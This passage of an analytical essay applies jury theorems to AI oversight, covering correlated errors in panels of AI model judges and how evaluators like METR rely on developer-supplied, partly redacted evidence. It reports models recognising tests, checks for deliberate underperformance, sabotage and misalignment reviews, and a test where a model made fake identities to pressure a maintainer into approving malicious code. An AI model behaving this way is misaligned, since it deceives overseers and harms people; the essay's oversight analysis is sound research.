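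In Ladha's formula, negative correlation helps by reducing V. Arrhenius and Markström give an extreme example in which the smallest possible majority is always right, though nobody can predict who will be in it. With nine judges, exactly five would be right each time, and each judge would be right only 56% of the time. The correlation between any two would be −1/8, the lowest possible average for nine judges. For *n* judges the lowest possible average is −1/(*n* − 1), because the variance of the vote share cannot be negative. Strong negative correlation throughout a large group is therefore impossible.

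Pivato suggests that cognitive diversity, opposing opinions or the two sides of an adversarial trial might produce negative correlation. But he notes that when voters split into factions, the harm from correlation within each faction may outweigh the benefit of opposition between them.

### Leaders, contagion and networks

Several older models specify where the correlation comes from, which lets us work out more about the ceiling. *Modelling dependence in simple and indirect majority systems* (Boland, Proschan and Tong, 1989) introduced two models of dependence that apply both to juries and to machines that work if most of their components do. In the opinion-leader model, the best known of the early ones, the correlation between two followers is the square of the probability that a follower copies the leader, if leader and followers are equally accurate. With an accuracy of 0.7, followers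 who copy 20% of the time have a correlation of 0.04 and a ceiling of 1, while followers who copy 40% of the time have a correlation of 0.16 and a ceiling of only 0.7, the leader's accuracy.

Copying a better judge can still make a small group more accurate. Suppose the leader is right 90% of the time and eight followers would each be right 60% of the time without copying. A majority of the nine is then right 80% of the time. If each follower copies the leader half of the time, the majority's accuracy rises to 90%, although the accuracy that a very large group approaches falls from 100% to 90%. The group of nine is then about as good as the leader alone, so most of the gain comes from giving the best judge more influence.

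In his 1993 model, Ladha replaces the leader with a hidden quantity that affects all judges equally, such as a common source of information. Using de Finetti's theorem on interchangeable judges, he found that under broad conditions a majority still does better than a single judge, but its advantage shrinks as correlation grows. Dietrich and Spiekermann later generalised this result.

Berg in 1993 and Ladha in 1995 used urns to model contagion between judges. Suppose an urn holds three white balls for right verdicts and one black ball for a wrong verdict. Each judge in turn draws a ball and returns it with another of the same colour. The first judge is right with probability 3/4, and if so, the second is right with probability 4/5. The correlation between any two judges is 0.2. A majority of nine judges is right 84% of the time. Adding more judges can't raise this above 87.5%, because early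 errors can make later ones so likely that black balls come to outnumber white ones.

Pivato's review reports that majorities in such contagion models are more accurate than individuals but do not approach certainty. Majorities do approach certainty in another urn model, where judges do not return the balls they draw. Each correct verdict removes a white ball and leaves fewer for the next judge, so the verdicts are slightly negatively correlated.

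In the contagion model, the judges influence one another, but their verdicts are interchangeable. By de Finetti's theorem, the verdicts therefore have the same probabilities as those of judges who never interact but share a common cause. A regulator would need to know how overseers worked to tell whether they had copied one another or relied on the same faulty report, because the pattern of right and wrong verdicts alone could not show which had happened.

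Pivato shows that near-certainty still holds for a much wider class of groups. His main condition is that the *average* covariance between voters' errors goes to zero as the group grows. Some pairs can remain strongly correlated, as long as they become a small enough fraction of all pairs. Each voter must also lean towards the right answer by some minimum margin, whichever answer is right.

Suppose judges come in groups of three, each group with its own body of evidence. Two judges have a correlation of 0.5 if they are in the same group and zero otherwise. The effective number of votes is then half the number of judges, so nine judges count as 4.5 and ninety count as 45, and it grows without limit as groups are added. If all ninety judges shared one body of evidence and every pair had a correlation of 0.5, they would count as fewer than two.

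Pivato applies the condition to social networks. If voters are correlated only with their direct contacts, and the average number of contacts grows more slowly than the population, the average covariance goes to zero. This can hold even when a few people have very many contacts. The average covariance also goes to zero when correlation extends beyond direct contacts, if it fades quickly enough with distance in the network. A large group is still nearly certain to be right after a simple form of deliberation, in which voters replace their opinions with weighted averages of one another's, provided that no voter has too much influence.

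In finite electorates, the shape of the network still matters. Braha and de Aguiar simulated voters who have no information of their own and repeatedly imitate or oppose the people they meet. Those people include a few leaders who never change their minds. Networks dominated by highly connected voters produced stronger correlations, a smaller effective number of independent judgements and less accurate majorities than networks in which contacts were mostly local.

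The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects to any theorem, including Pivato's, that implies huge groups are infallible, and suggests treating that conclusion as an argument against the theorem's premises. The objection is convincing when all the judges depend on a limited supply of information. A shared report correlates every pair of judges who read it, however distant they are from one another, so adding readers does not make the average correlation vanish.

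### Conditions that a dozen overseers could meet

The effective-number formula can hold exactly for twelve overseers if they are about equally accurate. If they all work from one developer's materials, and the reliability of that evidence and each overseer's competence at reading it are both 0.9, the twelve count as 2.27 independent votes. A thirteenth would raise that to 2.29.

The assumption that overseers are interchangeable is harder to defend if a regulator knows that some have more staff or deeper access than others. The claim that a majority of them is nearly certain to be right is even harder to defend, because it requires that materials from a single developer never mislead most of them.

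Pivato's main condition concerns a group that grows without limit, so it does not apply to a fixed group of twelve overseers. A regulator can still ask whether a thirteenth would be nearly uncorrelated with most of the existing twelve. An overseer with its own source of evidence might be, but one that reads the same file as the others would not.

The correlation is hard to estimate even when the truth is later known. Suppose twelve overseers have judged twenty AI systems whose dangers are now known. The record contains 240 verdicts but only twenty bodies of evidence. If one body of evidence in ten is misleading, there is a 12% chance that none of the twenty is misleading. The overseers' errors would then look independent, and no one could tell from the record that accuracy has a ceiling of 0.9.

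## Experiments with panels of AI models judging the same items

Twenty known cases are too few for a regulator to tell whether overseers tend to err together. Researchers who study AI models as judges can test as many models as they like on thousands of questions with reference answers, and can ensure that every judge reads the same text and sees no other judge's verdict. Companies and researchers already use panels of model judges to grade other models' output, hoping that models from different developers will make different mistakes.

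### Nine judges worth about two

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. In the main task, a judge reads two sentences and decides whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. People may disagree, for example, about whether "a man is playing a guitar on a stage" entails that he has an audience. One hundred people had labelled each item, and their most common label was the reference answer. Kohli sampled 1,000 items, a third of them from those on which people disagreed most.

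Kohli repeated the test on three other sets of 1,000 items. The first uses the same task with different sentences. In the second, the models judge which of two hypotheses better explains what happened between two events. In the third, RewardBench, they judge which of two answers to a request is better.

| Task | Mean error correlation | Effective votes of nine judges | Majority accuracy | Prediction for independent judges | Best single judge |
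|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, main set | 0.39 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 94.0% | 71.8% |
| Sentence pairs, second set | 0.35 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 91.7% | 84.2% |
| Competing hypotheses | 0.33 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 96.3% | 91.2% |
| RewardBench | 0.44 | 1.99 | 92.7% | 99.5% | 95.5% |

On the main set, the judges were right 67.5% of the time on average. The majority did better than that, but no better than the best judge. Identifying the best judge requires reference answers, and someone without them would still have gained a few points by taking the majority verdict. Unanimity was much weaker evidence than Condorcet's model implies. All nine judges agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 29 of them (9.1%), whereas Kohli calculates that independent judges would be wrong on about 0.02% of unanimous items.

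The predictions for independent judges come from a simulation. Kohli sorted the items into three groups by how much people disagreed about them, then measured how often each judge gave each label for each reference answer within each group. The simulation used these frequencies to draw each judge's verdict independently. It accounts for differences in accuracy, each judge's labeling habits and some shared difficulty. Shared difficulty explained only 7% of the 22-point shortfall on the main set, or 13.5% when Kohli used ten groups instead of three.

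Human disagreement is only a rough guide to what models find difficult, so the simulation cannot remove all shared difficulty. Holding the item fixed would remove almost all of the correlation, because a model gives nearly the same answer to an item every time with the settings Kohli used. As in the New Jury Theorem, the majority fails on problems that are hard for most of the judges.

Kohli also calculated the effective number of votes for every possible smaller panel. Two judges count as 1.45 votes on average, three as 1.69, five as 1.96 and all nine as 2.18. If further judges were as correlated as these, no panel of any size could count as more than 2.56 votes.

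More sophisticated ways of combining the votes made little difference. Weighting judges by their measured accuracy raised the majority's accuracy on the main set from 72.0% to 72.2%. A standard method that infers each judge's error rates from the pattern of agreement lowered it to 70.7%. Neither method recovered more than 11% of the shortfall on any task. Giving less weight to correlated judges recovered 21% of the shortfall on RewardBench but did worse than a plain majority on the competing hypotheses.

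The results don't fully support Kohli's conclusion that no weighting scheme can extract a third independent perspective from about 2.2 effective votes, because the effective number of votes does not limit accuracy. At least one judge was right on 949 of the 1,000 items in the main set, but the votes did not show which one.

Changing the instructions did not make the judges more independent either. The effective number stayed between 2.15 and 2.18 when Kohli reworded the question, reversed the order of the labels or added randomness to the answers. When the judges reasoned step by step before answering, it fell to 1.94 and the majority's accuracy to 69.2%. Judges from the same developer had a correlation of about 0.44, only slightly above the 0.39 for judges from different developers. The most correlated pair was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60.

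### Newer models and larger panels

Newer, stronger models are no more independent than Kohli's judges. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) gave the same three inference tasks to 32 models, including GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3. The 32 judges counted as 1.97 to 2.23 effective votes, fewer than Kohli's nine judges did on every task. These figures imply a mean correlation between judges of 0.43 to 0.49.

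The count depends on what the panel is for. Li and colleagues also measured how well the panel's votes reproduced the spread of opinion among the 100 people. By this standard, the 32 judges did as well as 2.3 to 3.8 people chosen at random. If further judges resembled the existing ones, even an unlimited number would do no better than about four people.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, compared leading commercial models with smaller open-weight ones, whose weights anyone can download. The judges chose the better of two answers on 400 pairs from RewardBench and 300 from a safety dataset:

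| Panel | Effective votes, RewardBench | Majority accuracy, RewardBench | Effective votes, safety | Majority accuracy, safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 1.41 | 93.3% | 1.37 | 68.0% |
| These three and three Gemini models | 1.88 | 90.0% | 1.96 | 67.3% |
| Five open-weight models | 2.77 | 70.5% | 2.32 | 69.0% |
| All eleven | 3.83 | 91.5% | 3.11 | 71.3% |

The RewardBench results confirm that a panel with a low effective number can still be highly accurate. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, and their error correlation was 0.56. When one of them was wrong, another was also wrong 64% of the time, 7.7 times its usual error rate. Yet their majority vote was far more accurate than that of the five open-weight models, which made more mistakes but shared fewer of them.

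### Choosing the same wrong answer

Two judges may both be wrong simply because a question is hard, but difficulty alone doesn't explain why they choose the same wrong answer when there are several. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often models do this on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. On one, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong gave the same answer 60% of the time, while random guessing among the wrong answers would give 33%. On the other, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

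Models from the same developer agreed more often on wrong answers, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different developers. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found still more agreement. When several models failed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, and the best single model on 90.5%.

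Shared errors also distort the grades that models give one another. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models. This judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked their wrong answers as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. The overrating was worst for models from the judge's own developer.

### Ambiguous items and imperfect reference answers

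Some of the judges' shared errors may come from the items rather than from similar training, because some items are ambiguous and some reference answers are doubtful. All nine of Kohli's judges were wrong on the same 51 items in the main set. Of these, 36 came from the third of items on which people disagreed most. On 22 of the 51, fewer than half of the people had chosen the reference label, so an "error" may mean only that the judge disagreed with the largest group of people.

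Ambiguity does not explain everything, because the nine judges still counted as only 2.67 votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed. Half of the errors on the 51 items were answers of "contradiction" when people had chosen another label, although "contradiction" was the reference answer on only 16.5% of all items. The judges seem to share a way of reading, much as the economic advisers shared a theory.

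Hossain and colleagues tried to separate item difficulty from other causes of the correlation among the leading models. On RewardBench, the correlation stayed at 0.47 after they adjusted for how difficult the open-weight models found each item, but fell to 0.28 after they adjusted for how difficult other leading models found it. The second adjustment reduced the correlation on the safety dataset from 0.42 to 0.19. Much of the correlation therefore comes from items that leading models in particular find hard. Similar training data is a plausible reason, but Hossain and colleagues did not vary the data, so the experiment does not show why leading models find these items hard.

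Kohli estimated that ten people count as 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes on the inference tasks, about twice the figure for nine models. But the comparison favours people, because Kohli drew the simulated human votes from the same 100 labels that determined the reference answers. If most people misread an item in the same way, their mistake becomes the reference answer, so a large enough human panel would be right by definition. The figures also describe people hired to label sentences, and experts with the same training might share more of their errors.

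*The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) avoids human labels by asking models to predict the results of real A/B tests, which compare how users respond to two versions of a product. Sixteen votes from a single model counted as only 1.9 to 2.6 independent votes. Judges that differed in model or instructions agreed with each other three to four times as strongly as they agreed with the real results. But a test's description may not reveal how users will react, so the evidence may be at fault rather than the judges.

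### When mixed panels help

Panels did better in other experiments. In *SynthAVE*, Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026) used seven models, each with three sets of instructions, to check product descriptions for Amazon. The errors of these 21 judges had a correlation of 0.36, so the panel was worth only about 2.6 independent votes, but no single judge was more accurate than the majority. A panel of three different models was right 91.8% of the time, compared with 89.9% for a panel of one model given three sets of instructions.

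The scoring favoured the majority, however. Each item began with a computer-generated label, and an expert reviewed the label only if the majority disagreed with it. The other 89% of the labels counted as correct without review. An expert checked 400 of these and found 12 wrong.

*LLMs as a Jury* reports a larger gain when models solve problems themselves. On 30 competition mathematics problems, the most common answer from four different models was right 70% of the time, compared with 43% for the most common of 32 answers from one model. Errors had a correlation of 0.68 across repeated answers from one model and 0.47 across models from different developers. Unanimous panels were right 99.5% of the time on a larger set of mathematics problems, but only 77% on graduate-level science questions.

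Mathematics suits this method because models can give different wrong answers to the same problem. If two models find the right number and two others each give a different wrong one, the right number gets the most votes. If the verdict can only be "dangerous" or "safe", the two mistaken judges must agree with each other, so the vote is tied.

Panels rarely beat their best member when the members differ greatly in skill. In *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (2026), the majority vote beat the best member in 10% of all possible panels of three models. The figure was 19% when the researchers identified the best member on one half of the questions and compared it with the panel on the other half, which is closer to what a user could do. The best three-judge panel in *SLMJury* (2026) beat the best single judge by 0.06 percentage points, and every panel that debated did worse than its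 strongest member did alone. *Quantifying Diversity of Thought* (2026) found that equal weighting works best for models of similar accuracy that make different mistakes. For one pair of models that differed widely in accuracy, combining them helped only if the weaker one had between a twelfth and a sixth of the weight.

Choosing judges carefully can help more than adding them. Li and colleagues started with panels of the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced one or two of them with judges that ranked 15th or lower. The best replacements raised the majority's accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points and made the panel more diverse, because the judges they replaced had largely duplicated one another. Li and colleagues chose and tested these panels on the same items, so the gain might be smaller on new ones.

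### How often independent judges would disagree

A regulator without reference answers can still see how often judges disagree. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculated how often independent advisers would split with at least two on each side. Nine advisers with a competence of 0.7 would split this way 80% of the time. As more advisers are added, such splits become almost certain, even though the majority becomes more reliable. If competence is below 0.8, a split eventually becomes more likely than a correct majority.

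A panel may have common causes of error if it splits much less often than independent judges would. Sasahara and colleagues call this gap a "dissent deficit" and studied it with theory and simulations, without data from real panels. Kohli's results allow a rough check for it. Independent judges who were each right 67.5% of the time would have at most one dissenter on about 16% of items, but Kohli's judges had at most one on 50%.

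Part of this difference arises because some items are easy for everyone, so Sasahara and colleagues advise adjusting for difficulty and unequal competence first. Even after this adjustment, a deficit does not show how strong the dependence is or whether the judges are wrong.

### From model judges to overseers

The experiments show that models from competing companies share errors without communicating. People working separately have also shared errors. Sasahara and colleagues cite a 1986 study by Knight and Leveson on dependent failures in separately written versions of a program. Overseers who use models to grade an AI system's behaviour may also bring the models' shared errors into their own assessments, especially if the judge and the system come from the same developer.

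The figure of about two effective votes describes particular models on particular tasks, so it does not apply to real overseers. Most of these judges read a few sentences and answered with a single word, and none could look for more evidence. An overseer can spend weeks on one system, question the developer's engineers and design a new test when the results are unclear. The advantage of real overseers depends on whether they can gather more evidence and do so.

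Tests on AI systems with known flaws could also measure how many errors overseers share, though Kohli's estimate of the effective number became stable only after 200 to 300 items. Running that many short test cases might be feasible, but fully evaluating that many systems would take years.

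## What the overseers of AI developers see in common

Nobody has measured how often the overseers of AI developers err together, but evaluators publish accounts of what a developer gave them, what they had to leave out and what they could not conclude. Most of the detailed accounts come from METR, and many concern its work with Anthropic. These accounts make it possible to draw a causal diagram of AI oversight and test the premises of the theorem on common evidence against it.

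### From the company's records to the verdicts

In its simplest form, the diagram is a chain:

the state → the model and the company's records → what the developer supplies → the overseers' verdicts

If a system is dangerous, the danger affects how the model behaves, and therefore what the developer's test results, logs and incident reports contain. The developer gives overseers some of these records and access to some version of the model. If the danger can affect the overseers' verdicts only through what they are given, a danger that leaves no trace there cannot affect any verdict, however many overseers there are.

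Information can go missing at every step. Staff may never test for a particular danger, or a summary may omit something in the records. Either gap lowers *c*, the reliability of the evidence.

Such gaps can arise in good faith. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in a risk report on its own models that there had been an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous uses, which it had not noticed earlier. Anyone who relied on the company's account during those months would have shared its mistake.

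Some evidence reaches overseers without going through the developer. Anyone can test an open-weight model without asking permission, and the public sometimes learns of incidents from the people they affected. METR (2026) relied on such evidence in a review that May. Anthropic had argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR found that the company's staff survey gave little evidence either way, partly because the sample was small, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". The argument also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it.

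METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had relied only on the evidence in Anthropic's report. It accepted the conclusion because its own tests and the lack of public reports of the model automating any key field suggested that the model was not capable enough.

This route works much less well for a model that a company uses only internally. Outsiders cannot report what such a model has done, so the absence of public reports is not reassuring. An overseer can test the model only if the developer allows it.

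### What METR received

METR's access has varied between projects. METR tested GPT-5 before OpenAI released it in 2025, and used an AI system to review the model's reasoning. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), this review helped establish that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. OpenAI also answered an "assurance checklist", which made METR more confident that the test results were not misleading, so METR's confidence rested partly on what OpenAI told it. Sato, who contributed to the evaluation, later listed what METR had redacted: details of the checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and some context about an interim report. None of these redactions affected the conclusions.

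Anthropic supplied more documents for two METR reviews of its "sabotage" reports, which assess whether its models might act to undermine people's work or safety. For the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), reviewers received both redacted and unredacted drafts. They warned that their practices at the time would not hold up if a developer tried to game the review. For the *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 4.6, reviewers again had the unredacted report and other materials. They found the evidence generally clear, though more analysis would have improved it in places.

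METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assesses the risk that AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI are misaligned, meaning that they pursue aims their developers did not intend. By contrast, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied on a single document, Anthropic's internal version of its August report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither.

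| METR's project | What METR had | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, summer 2025 | The model, its reasoning, OpenAI's checklist answers | Readers could not see the full checklist |
| Anthropic's sabotage report, October 2025 | Redacted and unredacted drafts, other materials | Not robust to a developer gaming the review |
| Agents inside four companies, February–March 2026 | Participation by all four companies | A pilot with a one-month window |
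| Sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026 | Unredacted report, other materials | Some analysis incomplete |
| Automated research, Anthropic's February report (May 2026) | The report, other non-public materials, METR's own tests | Anthropic's evidence did not support its conclusion |
| Misalignment, Anthropic's August report (October 2026) | The internal report only | No other evidence from Anthropic |
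| Speed of research at Anthropic, November 2026 | Internal data, interviews, private risk report | Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence |

In several of these projects METR judged an argument the developer had written, so even its criticisms depended partly on what the developer had chosen to measure. Anthropic's February report, for example, drew on the company's internal research tests, its monitoring for signs of acceleration and the staff survey. METR received some of this non-public evidence through other collaborations and did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave it out of the report.

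Overseers that design their own tests depend less on the developer's choices. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) relays Anthropic's account of a test by Britain's AI Security Institute, during which Claude Mythos 5 created fake identities to pressure a real software maintainer to approve malicious code. The institute said its investigations found no evidence of real-world harm. An overseer who only read the developer's existing documents could not have produced the test result.

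### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's most detailed investigation inside a developer concerned the speed of AI research. If AI systems help to build better AI systems, progress could accelerate until people can no longer understand or control the results. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff examined whether this acceleration had begun at Anthropic. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI, according to the summary in Bot Mutiny.

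Anthropic announced wider access in *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October 2026, saying it had begun to give a METR team "employee-like access". Kanehiro Akinai reported in a 2026 article for the Japanese site Nihon Jiji Shimbun that the team had six people and nearly the same rights to use internal tools and systems as the company's own risk assessors. Anthropic also gave them work computers and office space. It could not veto publication of their risk analyses, but it could remove confidential information from METR's November publications.

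METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared on 5 November. Its main conclusion was that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade, about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR considered the estimate very uncertain and would not have been surprised by a factor nearer 1.3 or 3.

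The estimate relied heavily on an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave values from 1.1 to 2.9. METR got 1.4 when it included models from all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. The published figures are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

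METR guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the acceleration, again with substantial uncertainty. It was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause, though other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. AI could not yet contribute very significantly to the most important parts of training without human help, but researchers at the company described signs that it might soon.

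Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, reported some disagreements within METR's team. The result also calls for caution because many of the benchmarks were nearly saturated, meaning that the best models already scored close to the maximum. Progress on messier tasks, which are harder to grade, may have been slower. Another reason for caution is that METR did not try the unreleased models itself. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that METR neither requested nor received access to them, and worked from records and interviews.

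Anthropic also influenced what METR could investigate. Midway through the project, the company dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusion. A second evaluator who arrived the next week could have faced the same refusal. METR also acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. One member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so METR had a colleague without that conflict review the member's work.

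### What readers of the public version cannot see

Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its highest-level conclusions, disclose the redactions and describe in general terms what was missing. The missing evidence included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of forecasts and possible bottlenecks.

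Readers therefore know that important evidence exists but cannot tell whether they would interpret it as METR did. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both METR's staff and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to combine it. METR conceded that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

Anthropic's August report shows how much can depend on which version an overseer reads. The public version, as Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) summarised it, reported that AI was making research at the company significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI. A doubling is the threshold Anthropic uses for "dramatic acceleration", according to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*.

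The private version was less definite. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, which the company thought more likely to be too high than too low, though it also considered an overall factor above two plausible. METR used figures in the private report to calculate that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

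METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) came out on the same day as the larger assessment. METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might plausibly have already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. It also thought, as Chan and Huamani reported, that the public version understated the acceleration overall.

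Suppose a regulator had asked nine experts in August whether the speed-up might already have reached two. If all nine had read only the public version, most would probably have said no, and their agreement would have looked like strong support for the company's statement. Nine experts who had read the private version would have had much more reason to hesitate. The public wording may have been a defensible summary of an estimate just below two, but everyone who relied on it was missing the same information.

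Parliament is in the same position as those public readers. On 27 November 2026 the chair of a House of Commons committee wrote to Anthropic about the redactions in METR's report. White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that Anthropic could not give the committee the unredacted report or the omitted information. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

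Adding public readers to a panel can make its majority vote less accurate. Suppose everyone reaches the ideal reading of their evidence, which is true 90% of the time for METR's evidence and 80% of the time for the public version. On a panel of METR and eight public readers, the eight outvote METR whenever the two readings differ, so the panel is right 80% of the time, compared with 90% for METR alone. If the eight defer to METR instead, the panel is right 90% of the time, but its nine votes contain no more information than METR's one.

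Publishing everything has real drawbacks. Anthropic argues that some safety information could help malicious actors, and that information about training and computing power is commercially sensitive. Private access lets evaluators use this evidence without publishing it. But unless other overseers also receive the evidence, they benefit only through the evaluators' conclusions.

### What the law obliges developers to disclose

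Most of the current legal duties concern what developers write about themselves. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a transparency report. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services and send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Developers may redact trade secrets from what they publish, but they must describe the redactions and keep the unredacted version for five years. They must disclose the extent to which they involved outside evaluators, but the law does not require them to involve any.

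New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, likewise requires large developers to publish their safety protocols, and gives them 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state. It doesn't give outside evaluators a right to examine a model either.

The EU published a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Developers that sign its safety chapter promise to give the European Commission's AI Office their unredacted safety framework and a report on each model that might pose systemic risks. They also promise to have independent evaluators test such models, with some exceptions. The AI Act, the law behind the code, allows the Commission to demand documents and to evaluate a model itself, with access to its source code if necessary.

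The duties therefore affect the causal diagram differently. Publishing a framework or transparency report gives more people the same document. Incident reports can add new evidence, but usually only after something has gone wrong. The Commission's power to run its own evaluation is the most useful for adding evidence before something goes wrong, because the Commission can choose what to test. Its test may still miss a danger if the model detects that it is being tested.

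### Models that recognise tests

A model that detects it is being tested may behave better than it does in ordinary use. This can mislead several overseers at once, even if each writes its own scenarios, because the scenarios may resemble one another more than they resemble real work. A model can do this even if its developer did not train it to, and the developer's own tests may mislead the developer in the same way.

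In the system card released with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Anthropic reported that the model voiced a suspicion of being tested in about 13% of the conversations in an automated audit. The rate could be very different for another model or set of tests. The 13% figure counts only suspicions that the model put into words, so it may understate how often the model recognised a test, though recognising a test does not always change behaviour.

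The effect on a panel depends on whether the model recognises the overseers' tests separately or all together. Suppose nine overseers test a dangerous system. Each would find the danger with probability 0.7 if the model did not recognise the test, and never finds it otherwise. A safe system never causes an alarm, and one system in ten is dangerous. Let the probability of recognition be 0.3:

| | Recognises each test independently | Recognises all tests or none |
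|---|---|---|
| One overseer finds the danger | 49% | 49% |
| At least one of nine finds it | 99.8% | 70% |
| Chance of danger after nine clean results | 0.03% | 3.2% |

A single overseer performs equally well in both columns. But when the model recognises either all nine tests or none of them, the panel misses 30% of dangerous systems, and adding more overseers with similar tests would not reduce that share. Real panels probably fall between the two columns, because overseers borrow some methods and invent others.

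Reading the model's reasoning can help evaluators detect this problem, as METR did with GPT-5. However, the developer decides whether evaluators can see the reasoning, and it may not include every suspicion the model has. Similarly, Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that outsiders can hardly tell whether training has made a model safer or merely taught it to do well on alignment benchmarks. Overseers who rely on the same benchmark share that uncertainty.

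Claude Mythos 5 misbehaved during the British institute's test, which is encouraging because it shows that tests can still expose dangerous behaviour in a recent model. One such discovery can also be more useful than many tests that find nothing, because other overseers can examine the evidence for themselves.

### Whether the developer is the only route to the truth

The premise that all judges draw on the same evidence can hold even if the developer doesn't supply all of it. A news report that everyone can read, or a released model that everyone can test, adds to the common evidence. But in the autumn of 2026 METR had evidence that other overseers lacked.

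The theorem's premise is therefore close to true for people who read only what a company publishes about an unreleased frontier model. It is less accurate for a group that includes METR, which has private data, and the British institute, which runs its own tests. Anthropic also uses the nonprofit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, and is in early discussions with Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Each of these organisations adds evidence if it examines records or runs tests that the others don't, but if they all examine the same records, they mostly add interpretations of the same evidence.

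Even a mixed panel can be no more accurate than a perfect reader of all its members' evidence. For models that a company uses only internally, nearly all of that evidence still comes from the developer or with its permission. A refusal like the one that ended the check on computing power could lower the limit on the whole panel's accuracy.

### Whether the verdicts are independent

Overseers' verdicts are unlikely to be fully independent even once the evidence is fixed, because the organisations work together. METR partners with Britain's AI Security Institute, gives technical help to the European AI Office and belongs to a consortium organised by an American standards agency. METR and Redwood Research also spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. Such cooperation can spread mistaken assumptions as quickly as good methods.

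Verdicts can also influence one another directly. Mowshowitz wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that METR's assessment had led many people to expect faster progress toward recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. Responding to new information this way is sensible, but if those people later gave their own verdicts, a regulator should not count each as a separate confirmation of METR's.

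Redactions make such dependence harder to avoid. Cotra argues that outside scientists who can see the evidence only need to trust that evaluators are not lying, and can form their own views on difficult questions. Without the evidence, they can either defer to the evaluators or judge from less information, and they can't easily tell which evaluators are competent.

### How well overseers read the evidence

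The theorem also assumes that each judge is more likely than not to reach the ideal reading. METR found the miscounted survey answer, which suggests that careful reviewers do catch errors. But the evidence is often hard to interpret, and Cotra notes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control. She says companies' claims about this are too imprecise for anyone to verify cleanly.

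Specialists have also drawn different conclusions from the same company's figures. Anthropic stated that its models' overall effect on the speed of research was "well short of" a doubling. In a July 2026 note, a researcher at METR (2026) considered this consistent with researchers becoming more than twice as productive, because progress depends on computing power as well as labour. Redwood Research's best guess, made with low confidence, was that AI had the same effect as speeding up the staff's work by a factor of about 1.55. The two measures are not identical, but such differences suggest that specialists' competence at reading this kind of evidence may be modest.

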